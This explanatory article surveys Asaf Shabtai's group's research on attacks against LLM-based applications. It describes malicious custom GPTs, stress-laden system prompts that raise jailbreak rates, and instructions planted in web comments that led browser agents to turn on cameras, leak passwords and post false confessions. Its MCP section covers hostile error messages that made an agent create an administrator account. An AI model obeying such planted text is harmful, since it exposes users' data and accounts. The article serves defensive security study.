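# Asaf Shabtai's research on attacks against applications built on large language models

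## The research group and the parts of an LLM-based application that can be attacked

Asaf Shabtai is a computer security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. Since 2024, his research group has published papers on how attackers can manipulate software that relies on large language models (LLMs), and how to design such software so that manipulation does less harm. An LLM is a statistical model that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An LLM-based application is the software around the model, which passes text to the LLM and uses the output to answer a user or to act, for instance by sending an email. An agent is an application that chooses and carries out steps by calling other programs, known as tools.

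Shabtai is a full professor and heads a laboratory in the Faculty of Computer and Information Science, according to Ben-Gurion University's staff page *Prof. Asaf Shabtai*. He began working on LLMs late in his career. The online bibliography *Asaf Shabtai* lists at least 314 papers since 2006, including work on attack graphs, methods for detecting malware on Android phones, and attacks on image recognition, such as a patch that defeats object detectors and a mask that defeats face recognition. An attack graph is a diagram, derived by logical rules, that shows how one weakness in a network lets an attacker reach the next. The group later drew such graphs for AI agents. His most regular co-author is Yuval Elovici, also at Ben-Gurion. Rami Puzis, Sagiv Antebi, Edan Habler, Ben Ganon and Omer Hofman appear repeatedly as co-authors on the LLM papers, and dblp's listing *Asaf Shabtai* includes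 Dudu Mimran and Oleg Brodt as co-authors on the work about networks and cloud systems. Shabtai's views on LLM security are available from the papers, not from interviews or public statements.

### One request through an application

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with access to email and calendars, and an employee asks it to find a supplier's latest invoice and note the due date. The developer has already written a system prompt, which sets out the assistant's role and limits. The application places this text before every conversation, and users normally never see it. The application also supplies descriptions of the tools, here a mail search and a calendar, with the format for calling each one.

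The application adds the employee's request and sends everything to the model. The model returns text formatted as a tool call to search for mail from that supplier. Ordinary program code recognises the format, runs the search and appends the email it finds to the text so far. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a second call, to create a calendar entry. The calendar program returns a confirmation, which the application also appends, and the model runs a third time to produce the sentence that the employee sees. The model only produces text, and the surrounding code acts on the mailbox and calendar with whatever permissions the developer has granted.

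An attacker in the right position can insert text at nearly every step:

- A dishonest employee, or an outsider with a stolen account, can type into the request.
- Anyone who can send the company an email can supply the retrieved content, which takes no account and no break-in.
- A tool's results can carry hostile text if an attacker controls the tool, or if the tool passes on the words of strangers, as a web search does.
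- The publisher of a tool writes the description that the model receives before the first call.
- The system prompt is normally out of an outsider's reach, but it is wholly in the hands of whoever builds the application.

Hiding the developer's text gives little protection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any other hidden text, and to keep no secrets there. The security company Invicti relays this advice in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). An attacker who learns which tools an application has can attack them more precisely.

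### Why the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data

All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *s* stand for the system prompt and tool descriptions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for the retrieved email. The model computes a probability for each possible next token *y*ₜ of its output:

P(*y*ₜ | *s*, *u*, *d*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

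Everything to the right of the bar influences the output, and the formula does not give *s* priority over *d*. Developers mark the boundaries between the parts, and model makers train their models to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over retrieved text. But this priority is a learned tendency whose strength varies with the wording of the text, and no mechanism guarantees it.

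Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the database parse the command before it receives the user's text, so that the text can't change the command. An LLM has no parsing stage that would let developers lock in the command first. Developers also can't simply forbid the model to follow instructions in retrieved text, because many legitimate tasks depend on them. For example, an employee who asks the assistant to work through an onboarding checklist wants it to do what the document says.

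Prompt injection is text that an application's LLM wrongly treats as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user enters it and indirect if it arrives in outside content, such as the supplier's email. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, like the employee who asked an innocent question and may notice nothing. The group's study of agents that operate a web browser concerns the indirect form. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP uses a wider definition, which covers any input from an attacker or a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even by accident.

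A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its maker trained it to refuse for safety reasons, such as working malware. An injection instead makes the application act against the purposes of its developer or user. If the assistant forwarded the employee's mail to a stranger, it might break no safety rule, since forwarding mail is an ordinary task. A model that refuses every dangerous request can therefore still be open to injection. The two attacks can overlap because a jailbreak can arrive inside an injected document.

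Security engineers sort the resulting harm into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone with no right to it, as with the forwarded mail. Integrity fails when someone without authority changes data or triggers an action, for example by altering the bank account on an invoice. Availability fails when legitimate users can no longer use the system, perhaps because an attacker has used up its computing budget. One act can do more than one kind of harm. Deleting a shared document, for example, damages both integrity and availability. The group has also worked on two related confidentiality problems. In *Tag&Tab*, Antebi, Habler and colleagues (2025) test whether a given text was in a model's training data, which is a step short of extracting that data. *CodeCloak* (2024) deals with the leakage of a programmer's code through LLM coding assistants.

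### Custom GPTs: the builder as attacker

The group's first study of such applications considers an unusual attacker, the person who builds the application. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting paying customers make their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, without programming. Builders wrote instructions in plain language, uploaded documents as background knowledge, and switched on capabilities such as web browsing. They could also define actions, which are calls to outside servers. They shared their GPTs through OpenAI's GPT store or by a link, and those who shared only by link could stay anonymous to users. The pages looked similar either way, so a user could mistake an anonymous GPT for one from the store.

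Two months later, in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) built seven malicious custom GPTs, most of which posed as programming helpers. They grouped the attacks into three classes, one of which they called "malicious injection". This term refers to putting harmful code into the user's software, not to prompt injection.

| Class | What the custom GPT supplied | What the user had to do | Effect |
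|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability steering | Advice to install an outdated Java version, with code that triggers a publicly known flaw | Follow the advice and run the code | An attacker can run programs on the user's device |
| Vulnerability steering | Working PHP or C code with a common security hole | Put the code into use | The user's own program is open to attack |
| Malicious injection | Useful Python code with destructive lines in it | Run the code | Windows stops working and data is lost |
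| Malicious injection | Code that loads a library under a name almost identical to a well-known one | Install the library and run the code | The library's author can run any code |
| Information theft | A counselling conversation, copied to an outside server through an action | Confide in the GPT and approve the call | The builder obtains the conversation |
| Information theft | A link to an imitation login page | Follow the link and enter a password | The attacker obtains the account |

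Every attack needs some cooperation from the user, and Antebi and colleagues did not measure how often users would give it. In the counselling case, OpenAI had told customers that builders could not see their chats. The action got around that assurance, but ChatGPT still asked the user for permission before sending the data. The researchers expected that most people would trust OpenAI's platform and approve without looking at what was being sent, which is plausible but untested. They also acknowledged that some of their attempts failed, or that OpenAI's checks flagged and removed them, and they gave no success rates. The paper shows that a builder could make such applications with little effort in early 2024, but it does not estimate how many people were harmed by them.

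None of these attacks is a prompt injection by OWASP's definition, because the model does exactly what the developer intended. A defence that makes the model follow its system prompt more closely would therefore not help, and might make matters worse. The platform or the user has to provide the protection.

Antebi and colleagues proposed five countermeasures and tried two of them. In the first trial, they gave ChatGPT a transcript of each malicious conversation and asked it to point out any security flaw or harmful code. It flagged every conversation except those involving information theft, probably because a transcript of a sympathetic counselling session contains nothing suspicious when the harm lies in where the text is sent. In the second trial, they gave ChatGPT the builder's instructions, knowledge files and actions, and it identified the attack in every case. The second check looks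 better, and a platform could run it before publishing a GPT. But the researchers tested it only on their own attacks and, as they pointed out, had not tried to disguise the instructions from a reviewing model. They also reported no trial on harmless GPTs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The researchers did not test the other three proposals. The first is for OpenAI to inspect GPTs before release, verify builders' identities and let users rate each GPT's safety. The second is to display links as full addresses, so that a misleading label cannot hide the destination. The third is to scan outgoing calls for personal data, warn the user and show exactly what the call contains.

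The store later gained user ratings and a rule that a GPT with actions needs a privacy policy before publication. Both appear in Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, a study from Macquarie University in Australia with no link to Shabtai's group. However, general ratings are a weak signal of safety, because a programming helper could earn excellent ratings for code that works but contains a hidden vulnerability.

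The Australian study examined the more familiar case, in which the user attacks an application that someone else has built. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent prepared hostile prompts to 14,904 custom GPTs, drawn at random from a collection of about 349,000. They scored each response 1 if it was in a set of responses that the GPT should not give, and 0 otherwise. About 92% of the GPTs disclosed their system prompts, 91% produced phishing material, and 31% failed all seven tests. They call all of these prompts jailbreaks, although extracting a system prompt is closer to direct injection. The scores do not measure how much damage a response could do. The results concern models from 2025 and earlier, and several generations have followed.

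OpenAI is withdrawing custom GPTs. By August 2026, holders of personal accounts could no longer create or publish them, according to help text that a user copied into a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Creation in the affected business workspaces ended on 26 October, and OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with later dates for some organisations. Plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps, replace custom GPTs. Januschewsky's guide for small businesses, *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (2026), explains that instructions, knowledge files and connected apps carry over but custom actions do not, and that every new plugin starts out private.

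Migration therefore cuts off the connection the counselling GPT used to send out its conversations, at least until a builder sets up a new one. The malicious programming helpers needed only instructions, which carry over. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* presents the change as a way to bring instructions and tools together, so there is no good reason to read it as a response to the 2024 findings.

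### Prompt injection in the 2026 ranking

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* and again put prompt injection first. For the first time, it compared practitioners' votes with a record of actual incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

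OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard against injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. This may well be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers had shown little interest. Public databases are also better suited to recording a flaw in a named product than a single email that misled one company's assistant. Injection's first place is therefore based mainly on the judgement of practitioners.

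The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, OWASP's term for applications with more tools, permissions or independence than their task requires. It rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incidents supported the change. A successful injection does the most damage in such an application. According to Coker, OWASP's advice on injection is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's boundary between instructions and data, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, gave similar advice when OWASP (2026) announced its new guidance, saying that developers should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and place enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

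## Manipulating the model through what it reads: emotional prompts and instructions in web pages

In two of the group's studies, the user's request stays the same while other text in the model's input changes. One study adds a distressing story to the system prompt when the user makes a harmful request. In the other, the user's request is innocent, but the model also reads a stranger's comment on a web page.

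### Emotional prompts

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frightening text makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Of the ten models used, five run only on their makers' servers, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and five are free to download, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. In each test, the model had either one of 13 short texts as its system prompt or, as a baseline, no system prompt. Most of the texts came from an earlier study of anxiety in LLMs. Five described dangers such as an ambush, a hurricane or a home invasion, six described restful scenes, and two were emotionally neutral.

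The user's message was one of 520 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with no further jailbreak technique. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, was then given the request and the response without the emotional text, and counted a success only if the response clearly complied.

| System prompt | Responses | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
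| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stress | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Relaxation made no detectable difference. Stress raised the rate by 1.03 percentage points over neutral, which Kuznetsov and colleagues also express as an odds ratio of 1.67. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not:

(679 / 25,321) ÷ (164 / 10,236) ≈ 0.0268 ÷ 0.0160 ≈ 1.67

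The odds of a rare event are almost the same as its probability, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, 1.65. "Two thirds more jailbreaks" and "one more per hundred requests" describe the same result. The relative increase suggests that refusal training depends on context, which matters to people who design that training. But an attacker seems to gain little from one more success per hundred requests, especially as the paper cites existing jailbreak techniques with success rates of 88% and higher.

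Five of the ten models showed a statistically significant rise. Qwen3-8B had the largest, from 1.25% to 3.77%. For three of the other four (Llama-3.1-8B, Command-R7B and Gemini 3 Flash), the confidence interval barely excludes the possibility of no effect. Because ten models were tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would leave Qwen3-8B as the only clear case and Mistral Medium 3.1 as borderline. The results for the five models without a significant rise don't prove that they are resistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, complied so rarely that its odds ratio could lie anywhere from 0.49 to 9.96.

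It is also uncertain whether emotion causes the effect. All five stress texts describe physical danger and none of the comparison texts does, so the violent subject matter might account for the result. To support the emotional explanation, Kuznetsov and colleagues also used five psychological questionnaires, four on distress and one on resilience. They calculated how probable each answer was after each text for the five downloadable models. They treat the scores as a measure of how far a model's output resembles distress, and do not attribute feelings to it. Across 22 versions of the texts, scores on every questionnaire correlated strongly with jailbreak success, at 0.70 or more in absolute value. But the stress texts are high on both distress and jailbreak success and the rest are low on both, which is enough to produce such a correlation. Among the ten stress versions alone, the pattern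 disappears. The long military story scored highest on three of the four distress questionnaires but had the lowest success rate of the ten, 2.85%.

The researchers are most concerned about health care and crisis counselling, where the user is likely to be distressed. But their experiment put the distress in the system prompt, which an outsider normally cannot write. They did not test whether a frightened user's own messages have the same effect.

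### Instructions planted in web pages

Web pages are much easier for an outsider to write to. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied web-use agents, which operate a browser to complete a user's task. Such an agent runs the same loop as the office assistant that looked up an invoice, but it reads web pages instead of emails and clicks instead of making calendar entries. Some agents read the page's underlying structure, some read screenshots and some do both, so text in images can also reach the model.

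The attacker in this study can only publish content, such as a comment, review, advertisement or shared document. The attacker cannot alter the agent's software or the user's request, or see the model's reasoning. Shapira and colleagues also assume that the user has handed the task to the agent and is not watching.

They divide the attack into four stages. In the injection stage, the attacker places an instruction on a page that agents are likely to visit. In perception, the agent collects it along with everything else on the page. In interpretation, the LLM treats it as part of the task and changes the plan, and in execution the agent carries out the new plan with all its permissions. Ordinary browser defences do not stop this attack. Filters against hostile scripts miss the comment because they detect code and the comment is plain prose. The same-origin policy, which stops a script on one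 website from reading data on another, does not restrict an agent that can open both sites itself.

The paper's main technical idea is the task-aligned injection, which presents the attacker's instruction as help with the user's task. An explicit command to drop the task conflicts with the user's request, and a model or filter can look for that conflict. A task-aligned injection has no obvious conflict and resembles the directions on legitimate pages, so to catch it, the model would have to judge whether the suggested step makes sense for the task. In the experiments, models that correctly identified a travel site still left it for unrelated sites. Open-ended requests carry more risk because the agent plans its own steps and can include the attacker's among them.

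How much damage follows depends on where the agent runs:

- An extension-based agent works inside the user's everyday browser. It can use every account the user is logged in to, passwords that the browser fills in, and any camera permission the user has given a site. It can read local files if the user allows it.
- A local clean-browser agent opens a fresh browser on the user's computer. It starts without logins, though it may acquire some during the task, and it can usually read local files.
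- A remote isolated agent runs on a provider's server, away from the user's files and browser. OpenAI's Operator was a partial exception, since it could keep logins that the user had entered in earlier sessions.

Shapira and colleagues list nine payloads, the harmful actions an injection can cause. In the table, "remote with logins" refers to agents like Operator.

| Payload | Harm | Precondition | Agents exposed |
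|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the camera or microphone | Confidentiality | User has already given a site permission | Extension-based |
| Taking personal information | Confidentiality | Logged-in session or stored credentials | Extension-based, local, remote with logins |
| Taking over an account | Confidentiality and integrity | Passwords filled in by the browser, or a logged-in session | Extension-based, local, remote with logins |
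| Taking local files | Confidentiality | Access to the file system | Local, extension-based |
| Ending the task early | Availability | None | All |
| Endless repetition | Availability | None | All |
| Acting in the user's name | Integrity | Logged-in session or stored credentials | Extension-based, local, remote with logins |
| Redirection to a site of the attacker's choice | Integrity | None | All |
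| False answers to the user | Integrity | None | All |

Isolation and narrow permissions can block the five payloads that have a precondition. The other four require only that the agent read the page, so even a well-isolated agent can return a false summary.

### What the 2025 experiments measured

The researchers built a travel website called City-Explorer, posted hostile comments and images on it, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. They document eight successful attacks. Do Browser, an extension-based agent, joined a video meeting with the camera on, sent out a saved Facebook password and posted a false confession of theft on Twitter. Browser Use, a local agent, sent a system file to the attacker's server. OpenOperator, a remote agent, reloaded a page until it crashed. OpenAI's Operator posted an embarrassing comment, went to a news site, and described New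 York City instead of summarising the page. OpenAI's safeguards made it considerably harder to get Operator to take high-risk actions but did not stop every attack.

These runs show that the effects were possible, but not how often they would occur. They cover only seven of the nine payloads, because the paper has no worked example of an agent taking personal information or ending a task early.

The measured rates come from Browser Use alone, running on models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 20 trials for each combination of payload and model, denial of service and phishing succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials, and file theft and social media posting in 80 to 100%. Twenty trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. If *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* the number of trials, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

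(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 58 to 92% for 16 successes in 20 trials, and about 84 to 100% for 20 in 20. The attacks clearly worked more often than not, but there were too few trials to rank the payloads or the models.

The interval also covers only chance variation between repeated trials, not variation across websites, tasks or wordings. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex payloads when they moved to another model. A real attacker could do the same, since anyone can run Browser Use privately and practise on it. The rates therefore describe a prepared attacker on a site where the agent was certain to encounter the hostile comment. Shapira and colleagues' claim that task-aligned text works better than open commands is plausible, but they report no rates for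 open commands on the same tasks.

The researchers used their own site and test accounts for all the attacks, and notified the four developers before submitting the paper. They report a reply only from Browser Use, which acknowledged that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges.

*Mind the Web* describes manipulation through third-party web content as "unexplored", which is too strong. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) attributes indirect prompt injection to Greshake and colleagues, and its extension to web agents to the 2024 attack WIPI. The bibliography of *Mind the Web* does not list Greshake's 2023 paper. Shapira and colleagues added the breakdown of harms by type of agent, the task-aligned technique as they define it, and demonstrations on products in use.

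### Browser agents in 2026

Those products have since changed. A month after the paper appeared, OpenAI combined Operator's remote browser with other tools in a new agent (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and none of the 2026 tests below repeats the City-Explorer experiment on their successors.

Model makers now report far lower rates. Anthropic found no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios when it tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the protection comes from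 software around the model. For the older Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) also reports a success rate of zero for handwritten attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The main comparison had only 16 attack episodes per model because it excluded tasks that had no valid target for scoring. With those tasks included, one attack in 24 succeeded against each model, in both cases by halting a banking task. By the Wilson formula, zero successes in 16 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%, and zero in Anthropic's 129 with a rate of up to 3%.

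A single success rate also doesn't show how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 25 attempts would give a 99% chance of success. The actual rate rose much more slowly, so some scenarios must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed after only a few. Web pages allow an attacker to make many attempts, by posting many comments and waiting for many agents to read them.

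Broader tests from 2026 found attack success rates between the vendors' figures and those from 2025. In *INFUSE* (2026), a general agent benchmark, 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded. Newer models were not reliably safer than older ones. GPT-5.4 was compromised in 12.6% of runs, compared with 26.3% for GPT-5 and only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. In the browser tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), most models refused openly malicious instructions from the user, yet indirect attacks aimed at stealing data succeeded in up to 80% of cases. A model's refusals are therefore a poor guide to how well it resists indirect attacks. Injections consistent with the user's task also remain a problem. In *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), they succeeded in 32% of 576 tool-use cases and 67% of cases on a Reddit test set.

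Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet have put the agent into people's everyday browser, where it has the widest reach. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent in December 2025 and warned that injection was unlikely to disappear soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported. Within weeks, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington demonstrated on Atlas that a hostile page could obtain data from another site. They found the preconditions for the same theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, though it would still require a successful injection. Consistent with the group's analysis of browser defences, they concluded that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

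*AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data, and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, researchers disclosed a class of flaws in five agentic browsers. In one case described by the Cloud Security Alliance, a user's request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to give away the user's email and share files from Google Drive. These demonstrations do not give success rates, so they don't contradict the vendors' low figures. They do show that a low rate on a fixed set of scenarios does not rule out successful attacks outside that set.

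Attackers already plant such text outside the laboratory. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 32,187 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without, built around real injections that appeared on live sites between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection does not show how many agents obeyed the injections, but it makes it less likely that attackers' lack of interest explains why OWASP's data contains few injection incidents. The pairs also test whether a model can identify the hostile page, and even leading models wrongly flagged a substantial share of the clean ones.

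## Attacks through tools, generated code and chains of agents

An attacker can also plant text in the names, descriptions, results and error messages of an agent's tools. In one of the group's papers, this text influences a program that the agent writes, and in another, the agent passes the text on to other agents.

### Two ways of calling tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface that agents use to find and call external tools. Since its launch in November 2024, developers have built thousands of MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools. Usually, every tool description and every result goes into the model's input.

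Felendler and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, give the example of a user who wants summary statistics from a large CSV file, a table stored as plain text. With ordinary MCP, the model calls a tool to read the file, and the application appends the rows to the model's input. The model then has to copy the numbers into a second call to use a statistics tool. Each further step requires running the model again over all the text so far.

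In code-execution MCP (CE-MCP), the model writes one program that calls the tools. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. It reads the file, does the calculation and prints a few numbers, and only those numbers return to the model. The tools appear as files in a folder, so the model can read only the descriptions it needs.

A simplified count shows how much text this avoids. Suppose the tool descriptions take up *D* tokens, the task needs *k* calls, and each result has *r* tokens. The model runs *k* + 1 times. Leaving aside the request and the model's own output, it reads

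(*k* + 1)*D* + *r* · *k*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 5,000 tokens of descriptions and ten results of 2,000 tokens each, the total is 165,000. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, and CE-MCP largely removes it, because intermediate results stay in the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a case in which the design cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a 53% cut in token overhead on identical tasks, using a server that gives the agent a single tool for running Python code.

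Felendler and colleagues compared the two designs on MCP-Bench, a set of tasks that use real MCP servers. They chose ten of its 28 servers, including a unit converter, a Wikipedia reader and a scientific calculator. These ten servers have 94 tools in total. Of the 34 tasks, 20 needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. Each design ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

CE-MCP used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than ordinary MCP with all three models. It finished most tasks in a single program run, while ordinary MCP often took dozens of turns. It saved the most tokens on tasks with two or three servers. However, CE-MCP also had more unusually slow runs, mainly because the agent sometimes spent a long time looking for the right tool.

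Quality was about the same on most tasks, although CE-MCP did worse on some of those with three servers. The model had usually made a mistake in planning the whole program, such as leaving out a condition, which an agent working step by step could have corrected. There were only four such tasks, so the size of this disadvantage is uncertain. Ordinary MCP also did slightly better on some tasks that involved reading and summarising text from Wikipedia or Reddit. Three GPT-4o judges graded the results, but any bias towards their own model should have affected both designs about equally.

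### Why generated code is easier to attack

With ordinary MCP, the application handles one call at a time and can check each call, or ask the user about it, before running it. A CE-MCP program may contain many calls, and data passes from one tool to the next without returning to the model. If the program fails, the application gives the model the error message, and the model writes a new program. The tool's developer chose the wording of that message, which may also quote data from a third party, so an outsider's text can influence the next program the agent runs.

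CE-MCP can also keep malicious instructions away from the model. With ordinary MCP, an instruction hidden in row 7,000 of the CSV file reaches the model with all the other rows, but with CE-MCP it stays in the sandbox unless the program prints that row or an error message quotes it. Felendler and colleagues acknowledge that CE-MCP exposes the model to less text, but they tested only the risks it adds and did not measure how many attacks this reduced exposure prevents.

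Felendler and colleagues classified the risks using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the outside services the system works with. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe it as a conceptual map of the threats to AI agents. Felendler and colleagues assigned each of their sixteen attack classes to a layer and to a phase of the agent's work.

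| Phase | Attack class | Effect | MAESTRO layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool discovery | Instructions in file or folder names | The agent's plan changes before it writes any code | Data operations |
| Tool discovery | Misleading tool names | The agent chooses or uses tools wrongly | Agent frameworks |
| Code generation | Hostile text in requests, retrieved data or tool descriptions | The agent writes unsafe code | Foundation models |
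| Code generation | Hostile error messages | The agent rewrites its program to suit the attacker | Evaluation and observability |
| Execution | Tool output that becomes part of the code | Data runs as code | Agent ecosystem |
| Execution | Tool output inserted into commands or database queries | The command does something else or something more | Agent ecosystem |
| Execution | Disguised or delayed content | Harmful code passes inspection and becomes active later | Security and compliance |
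| Returned results | False values | The agent makes wrong decisions | Data operations |
| Returned results | Manipulated format | The agent misreads the result | Agent frameworks |
| Returned results | False roles or permissions | The agent assumes rights that it does not have | Agent frameworks |
| Runtime impact | Evaluation of hostile input as code | The attacker can run any code in the sandbox | Security and compliance |
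| Runtime impact | Use of dangerous system modules | The program reaches the operating system | Security and compliance |
| Runtime impact | Data theft | Sensitive data leaves the system | Agent ecosystem |
| Runtime impact | Access to files outside the permitted area | The program reads or changes other files | Deployment and infrastructure |
| Runtime impact | Exhaustion of resources | The system slows down or stops | Deployment and infrastructure |
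| Runtime impact | Attempts to escape the sandbox | The attacker may reach the host computer | Deployment and infrastructure |

The table lists ten classes of attack and six classes of harm. The harms, listed under runtime impact, can follow once an attack from an earlier phase has succeeded.

### Four attacks and the defences against them

The researchers tried four attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They built an MCP server for a database of people and the doors they may open, with tools to search the database, add users and grant access. In each test, they altered only the component that the attacker would control. They then gave the agent a harmless task, such as listing everyone with access to a certain door.

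| What the attacker controlled | What the agent did | Harm | Design affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file in the tool folder | Reversed the search condition and reported success | Integrity | Both |
| A tool's description | Kept breaking its own database connection and starting again | Availability | Both |
| The output of a lookup tool | Listed the doors of the wrong person | Integrity | CE-MCP |
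| An error message | Created an administrator account with access to every door | Confidentiality and integrity | CE-MCP |

Felendler and colleagues say that success rates were consistent across the two models, but they report only whether each attack worked, without percentages. They conclude that the design is more at fault than the model. Two models of similar age from one company are weak evidence for this, and more recent models might treat a suspicious error message differently.

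The last two attacks are also probably not specific to CE-MCP. In the third, the lookup tool returned another person's passkey. An agent using ordinary MCP would receive the same passkey and have no obvious reason to distrust it. In the fourth, a model using ordinary MCP would still read the error message before choosing its next call, and that call could add a user, although Felendler and colleagues argue that ordinary MCP treats the message only as feedback. CE-MCP probably makes the fourth attack easier, because the agent rewrites and runs its program automatically, but the tests do not establish that ordinary MCP prevents it.

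Each of the four attacks was meant to represent one phase, but the labels fit only loosely. The paper classes the fourth as false permissions in a tool's result, although it works through a hostile error message. An appendix marks six of the seven MAESTRO layers as tested, including the one that covers disguised content and dangerous system modules, although none of the four attacks used either. Most of the sixteen classes therefore come from analysis rather than experiments.

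In the proposed defence, ordinary software scans the code for dangerous constructs before the program runs, and a separate LLM checks the tools' names and descriptions for text that resembles an instruction. If it finds any, it stops the agent and alerts the user. The program then runs in a sandbox with limits on time and memory. Afterwards, the separate LLM compares the result with the user's request and looks for instructions in error messages before the agent sees them. Felendler and colleagues call these two LLM checks semantic gating.

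Together these measures blocked all four attacks in every trial. The paper does not report how much each measure contributed, but the attacks suggest which ones mattered. The sandbox could not have stopped any of them, because the agent used only tools it had permission to use. The code scan would have found little, because a program that adds a user is valid code. A time limit could have ended the second attack. Semantic gating must therefore account for most of the success.

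That makes the result less reassuring, because the judge is itself an LLM that reads hostile text. Felendler and colleagues say they did not test attackers who know about the defences and adapt to them. They also report no false-alarm rate for harmless tools. The success against the third attack is puzzling, since a wrong passkey looks just like a right one, and the paper does not explain how the wrong one was detected.

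A simpler precaution, giving the agent only the tools it needed, would have stopped the fourth attack however the model interpreted the error message. The task only required reading the database, but the agent could also add users and open doors, which OWASP calls excessive agency. Anthropic also warns that running generated code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

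### Attack graphs for systems of several agents

Some applications divide the work among several agents, with each passing its output to the next. A developer may check each agent separately and still miss an attack route that runs through all of them. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such routes, based on the attack graphs that Shabtai had long used for computer networks. The paper first appeared in June 2025.

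ATAG extends MulVAL, a 2005 program that uses logical rules to derive attack graphs. For an ordinary network, the user enters facts, for example that a server runs a program with a known flaw and that an attacker can reach the server from the internet. Under one rule, if both facts are true, the attacker can run code on the server. MulVAL adds this conclusion to the facts and keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows. The resulting graph shows which facts and rules led to each conclusion.

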